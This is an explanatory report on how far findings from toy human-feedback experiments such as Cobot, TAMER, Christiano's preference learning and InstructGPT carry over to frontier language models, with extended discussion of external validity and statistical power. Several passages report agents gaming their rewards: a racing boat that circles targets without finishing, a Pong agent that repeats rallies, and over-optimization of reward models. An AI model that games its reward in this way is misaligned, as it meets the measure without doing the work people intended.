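# How Far Human-in-the-Loop Learning Results from Toy Tasks Generalize to Frontier AI Systems

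## What human-in-the-loop learning experiments are

Human-in-the-loop learning, or interactive learning, is machine learning in which people's feedback during training shapes what the system learns. The feedback can be a key press that means "good", a choice between two answers or a written correction. Researchers first tried it on small agents in chat rooms, video games and simulated kitchens, often taught by a few dozen people. AI companies now use methods developed from that work to train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Many beliefs about how people teach machines still rest on the small experiments, and it is unclear how many hold for frontier systems, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The answer depends a good deal on experimental details such as who gave the feedback and what the researchers counted as success.

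### Agents, rewards and policies

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. For example, the agent might have to reach a goal in one corner of a four-by-four grid. The state is the square it occupies, and its possible actions are to move up, down, left or right. In the simplest version, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) describe in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each time step and 1 for reaching the goal. From the opposite corner, the shortest route takes six moves and earns −5 in total, while a ten-move route earns −9. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy until it collects as much reward as it can.

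Researchers usually write such a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much a distant reward counts. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and at 0 only the immediate reward counts.

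Grid worlds are popular because they are small enough for fast experiments and participants need no special knowledge. They are the standard example of a toy task, a small and fully specified task in which the experimenter knows the right behaviour. Outside toy tasks, the main difficulty is writing a reward function. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that drove a boat in a race. Its designers had given it points for hitting targets along the track, and it learned to keep hitting targets and never headed for the finish. Human feedback is one way around this problem. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that a person defines the objective and refines it during training, so nobody has to write it down correctly in advance.

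### Forms of feedback

In most of the older experiments, a trainer (a person who gives an agent live feedback as it acts) presses a button for praise or criticism. This is evaluative feedback, which scores the behaviour without showing what would have been better. In a comparison, the person judges which of two behaviours is better and doesn't have to pick a number. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the agent learns from the record. Language is the most flexible form because a person can use it to praise, correct, instruct or explain, but a program has to work out which of these the person meant.

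Demonstrations seem to be the most informative option, but they require someone who can do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often demonstrate behaviour other than what they would want from a machine. Judging takes less skill. Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that someone who could never fly a simulated helicopter may still be able to tell good flying from bad.

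Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that all reinforcement learning has humans in the loop, because someone always defines the problem, decides whether the agent is ready and chooses where to deploy it. That is true, but it makes the term too broad to be much use here, since this report is about experiments in which human feedback enters the training itself. Even this feedback varies so much that Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, needed nine dimensions to classify it. They consider comparing two outputs, the usual format for language models, a very limited way for people to express themselves.

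### From a chat room to Tetris

One of the earliest experiments was also one of the least toy-like. In *Cobot* (2000), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues put a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, an online text world where people chatted in shared rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users to each other, raising a topic of conversation, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Any user could reward or punish it with a typed command. Playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but for less.

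Over five months Cobot took 63,123 such actions, and 254 users supplied 3,171 rewards and punishments, or roughly one for every twenty actions. The feedback was very uneven, with 218 users giving it twenty times or fewer and one user giving it 594 times. That user loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for them chose roll calls with 99% probability.

The average reward fell over the five months, which would count as failure in a normal reinforcement learning experiment. Isbell and colleagues instead attributed the fall to users' tastes drifting as the novelty wore off and to satisfied users no longer bothering to reward Cobot. Their evidence for the second explanation is that two of the most dedicated trainers gave less feedback as the experiment went on, although Cobot had by then learned what they liked. Two people is thin evidence, and Isbell and colleagues listed irreproducibility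 among the problems of working in a live online community.

Later work used simulations that researchers could control. In one of these, Sophie's Kitchen, people taught a simulated robot to do a task in a virtual kitchen by sending it rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) found that untrained participants used rewards to steer the robot's next action as well as to judge its last one. Participants also tended to give more praise than criticism. Both findings are a problem for an algorithm that treats human rewards like points in a game.

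TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats human feedback as a different kind of signal, one that the agent learns to predict. The agent keeps a model of how much praise or criticism its trainer would give each possible action in the current state, and it takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. When the trainer presses a key to give feedback, the agent adjusts the model slightly to reduce its prediction error. If the trainer does nothing, the model stays the same, because silence may only mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention.

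TAMER in effect sets the discount factor to 0. The agent does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences before pressing the key. COACH, a later method, is instead based on the assumption that praise depends on what the agent currently tends to do. In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a human to label each action. The algorithm therefore spreads the credit for each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

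The TAMER experiments are a good example of a toy study. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car. Some were AI students or postdocs, and at least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers they would have about ten minutes to practice and fifteen for the real session, with one key for praise and another for criticism. They also suggested strategies, such as criticizing more often until the agent made the desired move and then rewarding it heavily. The AI students competed for a prize, their choice of Russian vodka or a dinner paid for by the experimenter.

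The researchers measured success by the number of lines cleared per game. The agent never received this score, but the researchers had told the trainers to train for the highest score. The experiment therefore measured how well people could teach an agent a goal that someone else had set, which is slightly different from how well they could teach it what they themselves wanted.

By their third game, the human-trained Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines, while earlier learning algorithms cleared five or none at that point. The earlier algorithms eventually did much better, with one reaching 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Over the first five attempts at Mountain Car, the human-trained agents beat an autonomous learner tuned for long-run performance. After that, the two did about equally well.

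### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

TAMER needs a person at the keyboard while the agent learns, which is practical for fifteen minutes of Tetris but not for thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this by using people's judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a piece of behaviour. The agent then practised with the model's predictions as its reward. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

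In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds. A comparison took three to five seconds on average. The simulated robot tasks used 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Results on Atari were mixed, and in Qbert the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour, with the researchers supplying the feedback themselves.

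Atari games and simulated robots still have the main convenience of a toy task, which is a true score. According to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), this lets researchers measure success objectively and run experiments faster, using software that imitates a human judge by preferring whichever clip scored more points. When Christiano and colleagues compared such software with real people on robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except in one task where people did better, apparently because the researchers had asked them to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

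The step to language models came with InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI and started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text fluently but often ignored instructions. Their procedure is still the easiest version of RLHF to follow:

1. **Collect outputs.** Labelers, people who rate or compare recorded outputs, usually for pay, first wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate these. The resulting model then produced several answers to each of a new batch of prompts.
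2. **Compare them.** A labeler ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so one sitting yields a lot of comparisons.
3. **Fit a reward model.** This model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The training assumes that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that labelers actually made come out as likely as possible.
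4. **Train against it.** The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts away from the version that imitated the labelers.

In grid-world terms, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action and the language model is the policy. The episode ends after one answer. The penalty in the last step is meant to limit over-optimization, in which training optimizes an imperfect measure so heavily that true quality levels off or falls. Steps two to four can also repeat, with fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers. Fresh comparisons help, as Christiano and colleagues had found earlier with the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, their agent sometimes learned to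 avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played the same rally over and over.

About 40 contractors, chosen with the help of a screening test, labelled the data for InstructGPT. They preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-size original. In practical terms this was a much stronger result than 66 lines of Tetris, but it was measured differently. An answer to an open-ended request has no true score, so the people who supplied the training signal also did most of the evaluation. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. They had not written most of the prompts, so they sometimes had to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences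 of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

### Human feedback in frontier training now

InstructGPT is several generations old, and laboratories have since added other sources of judgment to labelers' rankings. The fullest recent description is in Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Laboratories still pay for comparisons. Lambert describes contracts with data companies that run for about six weeks, with a small one costing around $500,000, and long written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. Professional workforces do most of this labeling for the best-known models. Companies also collect judgments from ordinary users, who click a thumbs up or thumbs down or choose between two answers. Some products use these clicks for training, and others use them only for evaluation.

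Some of the judging no longer involves a person. In AI feedback, one language model compares the outputs of another, and many newer teams use this method to avoid the expense of human data. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and automatically label correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected. A program can also check whether a response follows certain instructions, such as starting every sentence with a given letter. People then contribute earlier in the process, by writing prompts and devising problems hard enough to challenge the model.

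Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Anyone can look up which keys the Tetris trainers pressed in 2009, but almost nobody outside the laboratories knows who judged the answers used to train current chatbots.

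Even so, the main differences between the two settings are reasonably clear:

| | Toy task | Frontier system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges | Students, volunteers, a few contractors, sometimes the researchers | Professional labelers, users, other AI models, automatic checkers |
| What they judge | A Tetris move, a car's last half-second, a short clip | Written answers, conversations, code, solutions to hard problems |
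| Whether the person can check it | Usually at a glance, and the experimenter has a true score | Easily for some requests, only with expertise or long work for others |
| How long the behaviour lasts | A fraction of a second to a few seconds per judgment | From one short reply to a long task with many steps |
| How hard training optimizes the system | Minutes of teaching for TAMER, about a day on one graphics chip for an Atari agent | Large models, often over repeated rounds of data collection and training |

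The table's columns are two ends of a range. The Atari experiments fit the left column in most rows, but they already used paid contractors and a reward model. InstructGPT fits the right column, although each of its training episodes lasted only one answer. A finding that depends on one row may still hold when all the others change.

### Claims about people, methods and whole systems

The type of claim also matters. "Learning from human feedback works" can mean at least three things, and a single paper often contains evidence for all of them.

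Christiano and colleagues' experiments support three kinds of claim. The first is about people, who gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores. The second is about the ranking of methods. On the simulated robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from scores, and on Atari neither was consistently ahead. Software, not people, supplied all the feedback in this test. The third, supported by the backflipping robot, is about a whole system: this algorithm, with this feedback from these people, produced this behaviour.

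The three can fail for different reasons. A claim about people can still hold when the technology changes. Cobot's satisfied users seem to have stopped giving rewards, and the same could be true of people clicking thumbs up on a chatbot, even though the chatbot works nothing like Cobot internally. The claim could fail if the people or their reasons for giving feedback change. For example, a contract labeler has to keep giving feedback even when satisfied.

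Rankings of methods change more easily, because they depend on the task and on how much training each method gets. After three games of Tetris, TAMER was far ahead of every other method that Knox and Stone listed. After 3,000 games, the best of those other methods was clearing nearly 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER had at its peak. The first comparison is more relevant when a usable agent is needed within 15 minutes, but the second is probably more relevant when a data centre is available for training.

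Companies and users mostly want claims about whole systems, but these are the hardest to generalize. The 85% preference for InstructGPT reflects the base model, the prompts, the training recipe and the labelers who judged the outputs, so changing any of these means measuring again. Ouyang and colleagues tested a change of labelers by splitting theirs into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, and a separate set of labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. This is decent evidence that the result did not depend on the quirks of a few individuals. But the new labelers came from the same two hiring channels as the old ones, so the test shows much better how the result holds for new individuals than for a different population.

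## When a finding carries over to new people, tasks and systems

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on new labelers but changed little else, keeping the same hiring channels, kinds of prompt and models. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define external validity as the extent to which a causal relationship holds across changes in people, settings, treatments and outcomes. By this definition, a result has external validity only for a particular target, such as new contractors from the same hiring channels or doctors judging medical answers.

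### Causes, measures and realism

Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference that the researchers observed in the study. If keen trainers had all used one teaching method and bored trainers another, a gap between the methods might have come from the trainers. Randomly assigning people to methods deals with most of this problem.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what researchers want it to capture. Shadish and colleagues introduce validity with the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve mathematics problems by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to subtle cues from the researchers about when to start and stop. His taps were often correct, but they did not measure mathematical ability. The Tetris score in the TAMER study has a milder version of this problem, since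 the trainers were working towards the researchers' goal and not their own.

*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, argues that generalization depends more on the meaning participants give to the setting and their own actions than on resemblance to everyday life. Findings from a crude grid world might therefore carry over to chatbot users if people in both settings press a button to mean "do that again". Participants rating answers to questions they don't care about might provide little information about those users, even in a realistic chat window. Researchers also can't assume that participants will give a button its intended meaning. In Sophie's Kitchen, participants often used a button meant for judging past actions to steer future ones.

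A study samples tasks as well as people. According to the Brunswik Society (2022), the psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of a "double standard" because they chose their subjects carefully but then generalized to conditions outside the laboratory without any argument. The same complaint applies to research on human feedback. The TAMER study had a small sample of people and a far smaller sample of tasks, with only two.

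*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) defines external validity for machine learning as the probability that two independent replications of the same size give results within a chosen tolerance of each other. In the paper's example, researchers compare three language models on chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. They draw the positions at random from a pool and fix the number of worked examples given to each model. The general claim then covers other positions from the pool, but not other numbers of worked examples.

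By this definition, a grid-world study could have almost perfect external validity. Two laboratories could draw new mazes from the same generator and rank the methods the same way nearly every time. But the claim would cover only mazes that the generator can produce.

### The size of an effect and its sign

Matteucci and Neumann note that causal inference researchers assess external validity in two ways, which the political scientists Egami and Hartman call effect-generalization and sign-generalization. Effect-generalization is about whether the size of an effect carries over. Sign-generalization is only about whether the effect points in the same direction, and it requires much weaker assumptions.

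Whether the sign or the size of an effect matters depends on the claim. "Method A is better than method B" is a claim about the sign. A company deciding whether to spend a million dollars on labels needs the size, because a small improvement may not be worth the money. The sign carries over more easily than the size, but it sometimes flips, as it did in Tetris when TAMER lost its lead and fell behind with longer training.

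One way to support a claim about the sign of an effect is to vary the conditions deliberately and see whether the effect stays positive throughout. This works if the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. Five grid worlds of different sizes would be good evidence about a sixth, but it is hard to argue that the effect in a language model falls within their range. Tyson, a political scientist, shows that comparing signs across studies and comparing magnitudes test different concepts of external validity, so a replication can mislead people who have not thought about which one they need.

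### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Sometimes researchers can calculate what a result implies for a different setting. Suppose that cases fall into types, that the effect differs between types (statisticians call this heterogeneity), and that the target contains a different mix. Writing z for the type of case:

target effect = sum over all types z of [effect(z) × share of z in the target]

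In an invented example, human feedback raises the score of a system's answers by 20 points when people can check them and lowers it by 10 points when they cannot.

| | Checkable cases | Uncheckable cases | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−10) = +17 |
| Target | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1 |

The researchers would correctly report a large benefit, but a company that relied on the report would make its product slightly worse. A larger study with the same mix of cases would only estimate the 17 more precisely. Feedback breaks even when one third of the target's cases are checkable, and below that it does harm on average.

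The study contains enough information to predict the −1 if the researchers recorded which cases people could check. The prediction is uncertain, though, because uncheckable cases made up only a tenth of the study but make up seven tenths of the target. Each one therefore counts seven times as much in the prediction as it did in the study.

The formula also assumes that the effect within each type is the same in both places. This is a strong assumption when the types are as broad as "checkable". A person can check both a move in a grid world and a short piece of code, but feedback on the two might help by quite different amounts.

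### When the study never varied the feature

If every case in the study was checkable, as in most grid worlds, the measured effect of +20 points applies only to checkable cases. The formula also includes the effect on uncheckable cases, which the study did not measure. If that unknown effect is u, the target effect is 6 + 0.7u. This equals 20 if feedback works equally well on uncheckable cases, 6 if it has no effect on them, and −1 if it does 10 points of harm. The target effect is negative when u is below about −8.6. If we know only that effects cannot exceed 100 points in either direction, the target effect could be anywhere from −64 to +76.

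If a feature varied within the study, researchers can reweight the data. If it never varied, they have to make assumptions about its effect, and the best they can do is state each assumption and calculate the range of answers it allows. Collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow this range. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) follows a taxonomy by Egami and Hartman in treating features that never varied as a separate problem from a changed mix of people.

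A second study may not settle the matter either. In a simple case adapted from Boyarsky and colleagues, one study uses short, checkable outputs, another uses long, uncheckable ones, and the benefit of feedback is 12 points smaller in the second. The drop could come from length, checkability or both. Even if neither feature can change the effect by more than 10 points, length could account for anywhere from 2 to 10 points of the drop. So the effect on outputs that are long but checkable remains uncertain. Grid-world studies and frontier systems differ in at least five ways, so comparing them reveals even less about which difference mattered.

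Boyarsky and colleagues tried their method on microcredit experiments (small loans to households) in seven countries. They set aside the result for one country, predicted it from the other six and compared the prediction with the actual result. Six experiments allow at most five independent comparisons, but their model had nine terms for lending conditions such as interest rates and loan sizes. They therefore could not estimate at least four combinations of those terms, however many households took part.

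Bosnia and Morocco had almost identical true results, with estimated gains in household revenue of about 80 and 81 units, but very different predictions. With the full set of assumptions, the predicted range was 37 to 127 for Bosnia and −1,653 to 4,763 for Morocco. Morocco's lending conditions differed from the other countries' mostly in ways that those countries did not differ from one another.

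Even the Bosnian prediction is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that no interaction between lending conditions matters more than any single condition does. Under a milder version of this assumption, the effect could be either positive or negative. Allowing for sampling error widened the range to between −1,070 and 1,407. In four of seven ways of splitting the data for the analysis, no solution fitted both the data and the assumptions. These were randomized experiments that tested the same treatment on people, with three lending conditions under study, so there is no reason to expect that generalizing from grid worlds to language models will be easier.

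### From a grid world to a large model

"It held in a grid world, so it holds for a large model" is a short argument with several unstated premises. Written out in full, it is something like this:

1. In the grid world, human feedback caused the agent to improve.
2. The grid-world score measured the same quality that people want from the large model.
3. The people who judge the large model's outputs respond to the task as the grid-world trainers did.
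4. Feedback means the same thing in both places, so that the large model receives the same treatment.
5. The conditions that allowed feedback to work in the grid world also hold for the large model.
6. Therefore human feedback will improve the large model.

The argument needs all of the premises. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel make this point about causal generalization broadly. They argue that researchers need assumptions about construct validity to name the cause or the outcome correctly, and assumptions about external validity to name the conditions under which the cause has its effect.

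The differences between toy tasks and frontier systems attack different premises:

| Difference | Premise under attack | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional labelers and users judge, in place of students and volunteers | The judges respond in the same way | Pay, instructions and fatigue change why people give feedback and how carefully |
| AI models do some of the judging | Feedback means the same thing | The treatment is no longer human feedback |
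| The outputs are written answers, with no true score | The score measures what people want | Reaching a goal square is a fact, while a good answer is partly a matter of opinion |
| People cannot always check the output | The same conditions hold | The grid-world trainer could see every mistake |
| One judgment covers a long output or many steps | Feedback means the same thing | A rating of a whole answer carries less information about each part than a key press about one move |
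| Training optimizes much harder | The same conditions hold | Small errors in the feedback may not matter in a short session but may matter a lot after long training |

None of these differences weakens the claim that feedback caused the improvement in the grid world. Toy tasks are best suited to testing causal claims like this because the experimenter controls everything and can easily repeat the experiment. "It's only a toy" is therefore a poor objection to the finding itself, but it becomes a better objection to applying the finding elsewhere only when the critic can name a difference between the settings and explain why it should change the result.

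Each premise also adds uncertainty to the argument. If premises 1 to 5 each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The real premises are probably not independent, and the conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails. Human feedback did turn out to improve large language models, but the evidence comes from experiments on those models, and a reader in 2009 could not have deduced it from the Tetris results.

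Claims about people depend on fewer of these premises. For example, the finding that trainers give more praise than criticism depends on who the trainers are and what they think the buttons do. How hard anyone optimizes the system afterwards matters only if it changes the system's behaviour enough to change the feedback. Claims about which method is better depend on nearly all of the premises, but the premises only have to hold well enough that the same method still comes out ahead. For claims about a whole system, they usually have to hold well enough to preserve the size of the effect too.

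### What artificial experiments are for

Many artificial experiments are not meant to generalize to new people, tasks or systems. In *In Defense of External Invalidity*, Mook (1983) argued that critics often fault laboratory studies for failing to generalize when nobody intended them to. A psychologist may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do generalize, an artificial setting can make the evidence stronger.

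Early work on human feedback contains good examples of all of these. Sophie's Kitchen tested the theory that people use rewards only to judge past behaviour, and the theory failed. The kitchen was a simulation, but that matters little, because a designer who relies on the theory now has to show that people behave differently elsewhere. The backflipping robot is enough on its own to show that people can teach a complicated movement by comparing clips, without writing a reward function.

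Artificiality helps in cases like the Pong agent that learned to keep a rally going without trying to score. Pong is a very simple game with an obvious objective, yet collecting all the feedback at the start still went wrong. If a method fails on a task this easy, there is some reason to expect trouble on harder ones. The failure could come from something peculiar to Pong, but this inference is still better than assuming that a method that succeeds on an easy task will succeed on a hard one.

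Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, go further and argue that researchers who test theories should not try to maximize external validity in any single study. This seems like good advice for designing an experiment, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use the result. An engineer who cites a grid-world study as a reason to train a large model in a particular way is using the study to make a prediction, so Mook's defence no longer applies. Showing that an effect can happen does not show how often it will happen or how large it will be.

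### How well laboratory effects match field effects

In 1999, the psychologists Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman checked how well laboratory results predict field results by comparing the two for 38 effects, using meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones). The two correlated at 0.73, and they concluded that psychologists were discovering truth rather than triviality in the laboratory. Other researchers then cited the paper as a general reason to trust new laboratory findings.

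Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. After he removed one possible outlier, the correlation was 0.71, almost the same as before. The average hid large differences between fields:

| | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed sign in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All comparisons | 0.71 | 14% |
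| Industrial-organizational psychology (behaviour at work) | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26.3% |

Excluding industrial-organizational psychology lowered the overall correlation to 0.55. Small laboratory effects changed sign in the field 22.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% for medium effects and 2.6% for large ones. This partly explains why laboratory results in social psychology carried over poorly, since most of the effects studied there were small.

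A correlation can also overstate how well findings carry over, because it can be high even if every effect shrinks by half. Mitchell found that laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, and the average effect was 0.17. An average-sized laboratory effect could therefore easily be near zero in the field, or twice as large. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compared 203 pairs of pooled laboratory and field effects on work-related topics and found an average effect of 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.14 in the field.

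Individual cases can be worse. In one of the comparisons that Anderson and colleagues collected, ingratiating behaviour raised people's evaluations by 0.38 standard deviations in university studies but slightly lowered them in field studies.

These figures probably overstate how well laboratory results carry over to the field. The comparison includes only topics that have been studied enough in both settings to allow a meta-analysis, and researchers tend to abandon topics where they find no effects. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reviewed experiments from across the social sciences and also found a correlation of 0.73. They warned that the ad hoc way researchers construct such comparisons may distort the correlation.

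For human feedback, the figures are most useful as a rough guide to claims about people. Judging by them, a large effect on how people give feedback will usually go in the same direction outside the laboratory, but a small one may well not. The figures are much less useful for claims about learning methods, because a field study in psychology changes the setting but still studies people, whereas moving from a grid world to a language model also replaces the learner.

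### Guidance from 2026

The same questions arise in trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and measure how the system changes their performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for these trials, based largely on the types of validity that Shadish and colleagues described. It treats a single study as informative about one combination of model version, task, group of people and way of using the system. The result may differ with a later model or with users who have less experience of AI.

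The guidelines include a template in which the researcher names the population and task, the type of AI access, the estimated effect, the comparison and the period, then adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. For TAMER, the statement would read roughly as follows. Among nine people who taught Tetris agents in sessions of about fifteen minutes, TAMER produced agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, compared with five or none for earlier learning algorithms; claims about other tasks, trainers or longer training need more evidence.

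The template calls for random assignment, but the TAMER study compared its results with the scores of other algorithms, not with results from people randomly assigned to a different teaching method. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The guidelines also concern the effect of AI on people, so applying them to the effect of people on AI is an analogy.

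Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) show in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* that recruiting more varied samples, the obvious remedy for narrow studies, can backfire when money is short. They model a small pilot trial, a follow-up trial and then a decision to adopt the treatment for everyone. The treatment advances from each trial only if it passes a test of statistical significance. The aim is to maximize the expected improvement in the target population, counting zero for treatments that fail either test.

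The best pilot sample matches the target population when the budget is large enough, but consists of a single homogeneous group when the budget is small enough, because small pilots give noisy results. Suppose a treatment has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in one group and 0.1 in another, and the pilot can enroll 25 people. Under the model's assumptions and the usual 5% threshold for a positive effect, a pilot on the first group alone has about a 44% chance of passing. An even mix of the two groups has an average effect of 0.2 and about a 26% chance of passing. The mixed sample is more representative, but more likely to lead researchers to discard a treatment that helps both groups. With 2,500 people, a pilot with either sample would almost certainly detect the benefit, and the remaining risk would be that the chosen group differs from everyone else.

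The best group to sample depends on how large an effect the researchers expect in it, how well its results predict those in the target group, and how much each participant costs. This is a good reason to try a new feedback method first on AI students in a grid world, who are cheap to recruit and likely to produce a clear signal. But Li and colleagues assume that a significance test decides everything, and they don't claim that it should.

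The best pilot design also depends on the follow-up trial. If the follow-up is large and representative, it will identify treatments that worked only in the pilot group, so researchers can use the pilot to look for promising results. If adoption follows directly from the pilot, a single group is still the best choice under a tight enough budget, but researchers should put more weight on how well that group predicts the target. In the earlier example of checkable and uncheckable answers, a pilot on checkable cases alone would find a benefit of 20 points, and only a follow-up on the real mix would show the loss of 1 point.

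## What small samples can and cannot show

A pilot study with 25 people will often miss a treatment that works. When researchers do find an effect in a small study, they usually overestimate its size.

### Power, false positives and exaggeration

Suppose researchers test a new feedback button by randomly giving it to 20 trainers, giving the old button to 20 others, and comparing how well the trainers' agents perform. To put the result in a common unit, they divide the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual trainers differ. The quotient is called the standardized effect, or d. If the true d is 0.4, the average trainer with the new button does better than about 66% of trainers with the old one.

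An effect size of 0.4 is a reasonable guess for research on people. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of user studies in human-robot interaction, cites a summary of a century of social psychology in which the average correlation was 0.21, equivalent to a d of about 0.43. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* treats 0.35 as a reasonable average.

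Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when the buttons were equally good. If the buttons are equally good, a significant result is a false positive. If one is better, the study's power is its chance of producing a significant result. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, added two errors that can occur when the effect is real. A sign error (Type S) is a significant result in the wrong direction. A magnitude error (Type M) is exaggeration, which they measure as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

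With 20 people per group, the standard error of d is about √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.316. To be significant, an estimate must be about 2.02 standard errors from zero, or a d of at least 0.64. If the true effect is 0.4, it is only 1.26 standard errors from zero, and the study's power, its chance of detecting the effect, is about 23%. When the study does detect the improvement, its estimate will be at least 0.64 / 0.4 = 1.6 times the true effect, because no smaller estimate could have been significant.

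| People per group | Power if the true d is 0.4 | Smallest significant estimate | Ratio to the true effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14% | 0.94 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 51% | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.7 |

*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026) simulated large numbers of trials with a true effect of 0.5. At 20% power, the significant results averaged about twice the true effect, and fewer than one in a hundred of those in the right direction came within 25% of it. At 80% power, about 65% did. Results in the wrong direction were rare, at about 0.5% of significant results at 20% power, and became common only below about 10% power.

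The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If researchers published every small study, the individual estimates would be noisy but their average would be about right. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, criticized Gelman and Carlin's approach and called sign errors conceptually incoherent. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, which he co-wrote, recommends the critical effect size instead (0.64 in the example). Gelman replied that he still recommends both measures, although he rarely needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance. Both he and Lakens accept that selection inflates effects.

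A significant result from a small study is also more likely to be a false positive. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas for new feedback methods, of which 20 have a true effect of 0.4 and 80 do nothing. With 20 people per group, they should expect about 5 significant results from the good ideas and 4 from the useless ones. With 100 per group, they should expect 16 and 4. False positives therefore make up nearly half of the significant results in the smaller studies and a fifth in the larger ones. *Statistical significance does not imply a real effect* makes the same point by comparing experiments with 11 and 64 medical residents per condition. Running several tests increases the risk further, since five independent tests of useless ideas have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive.

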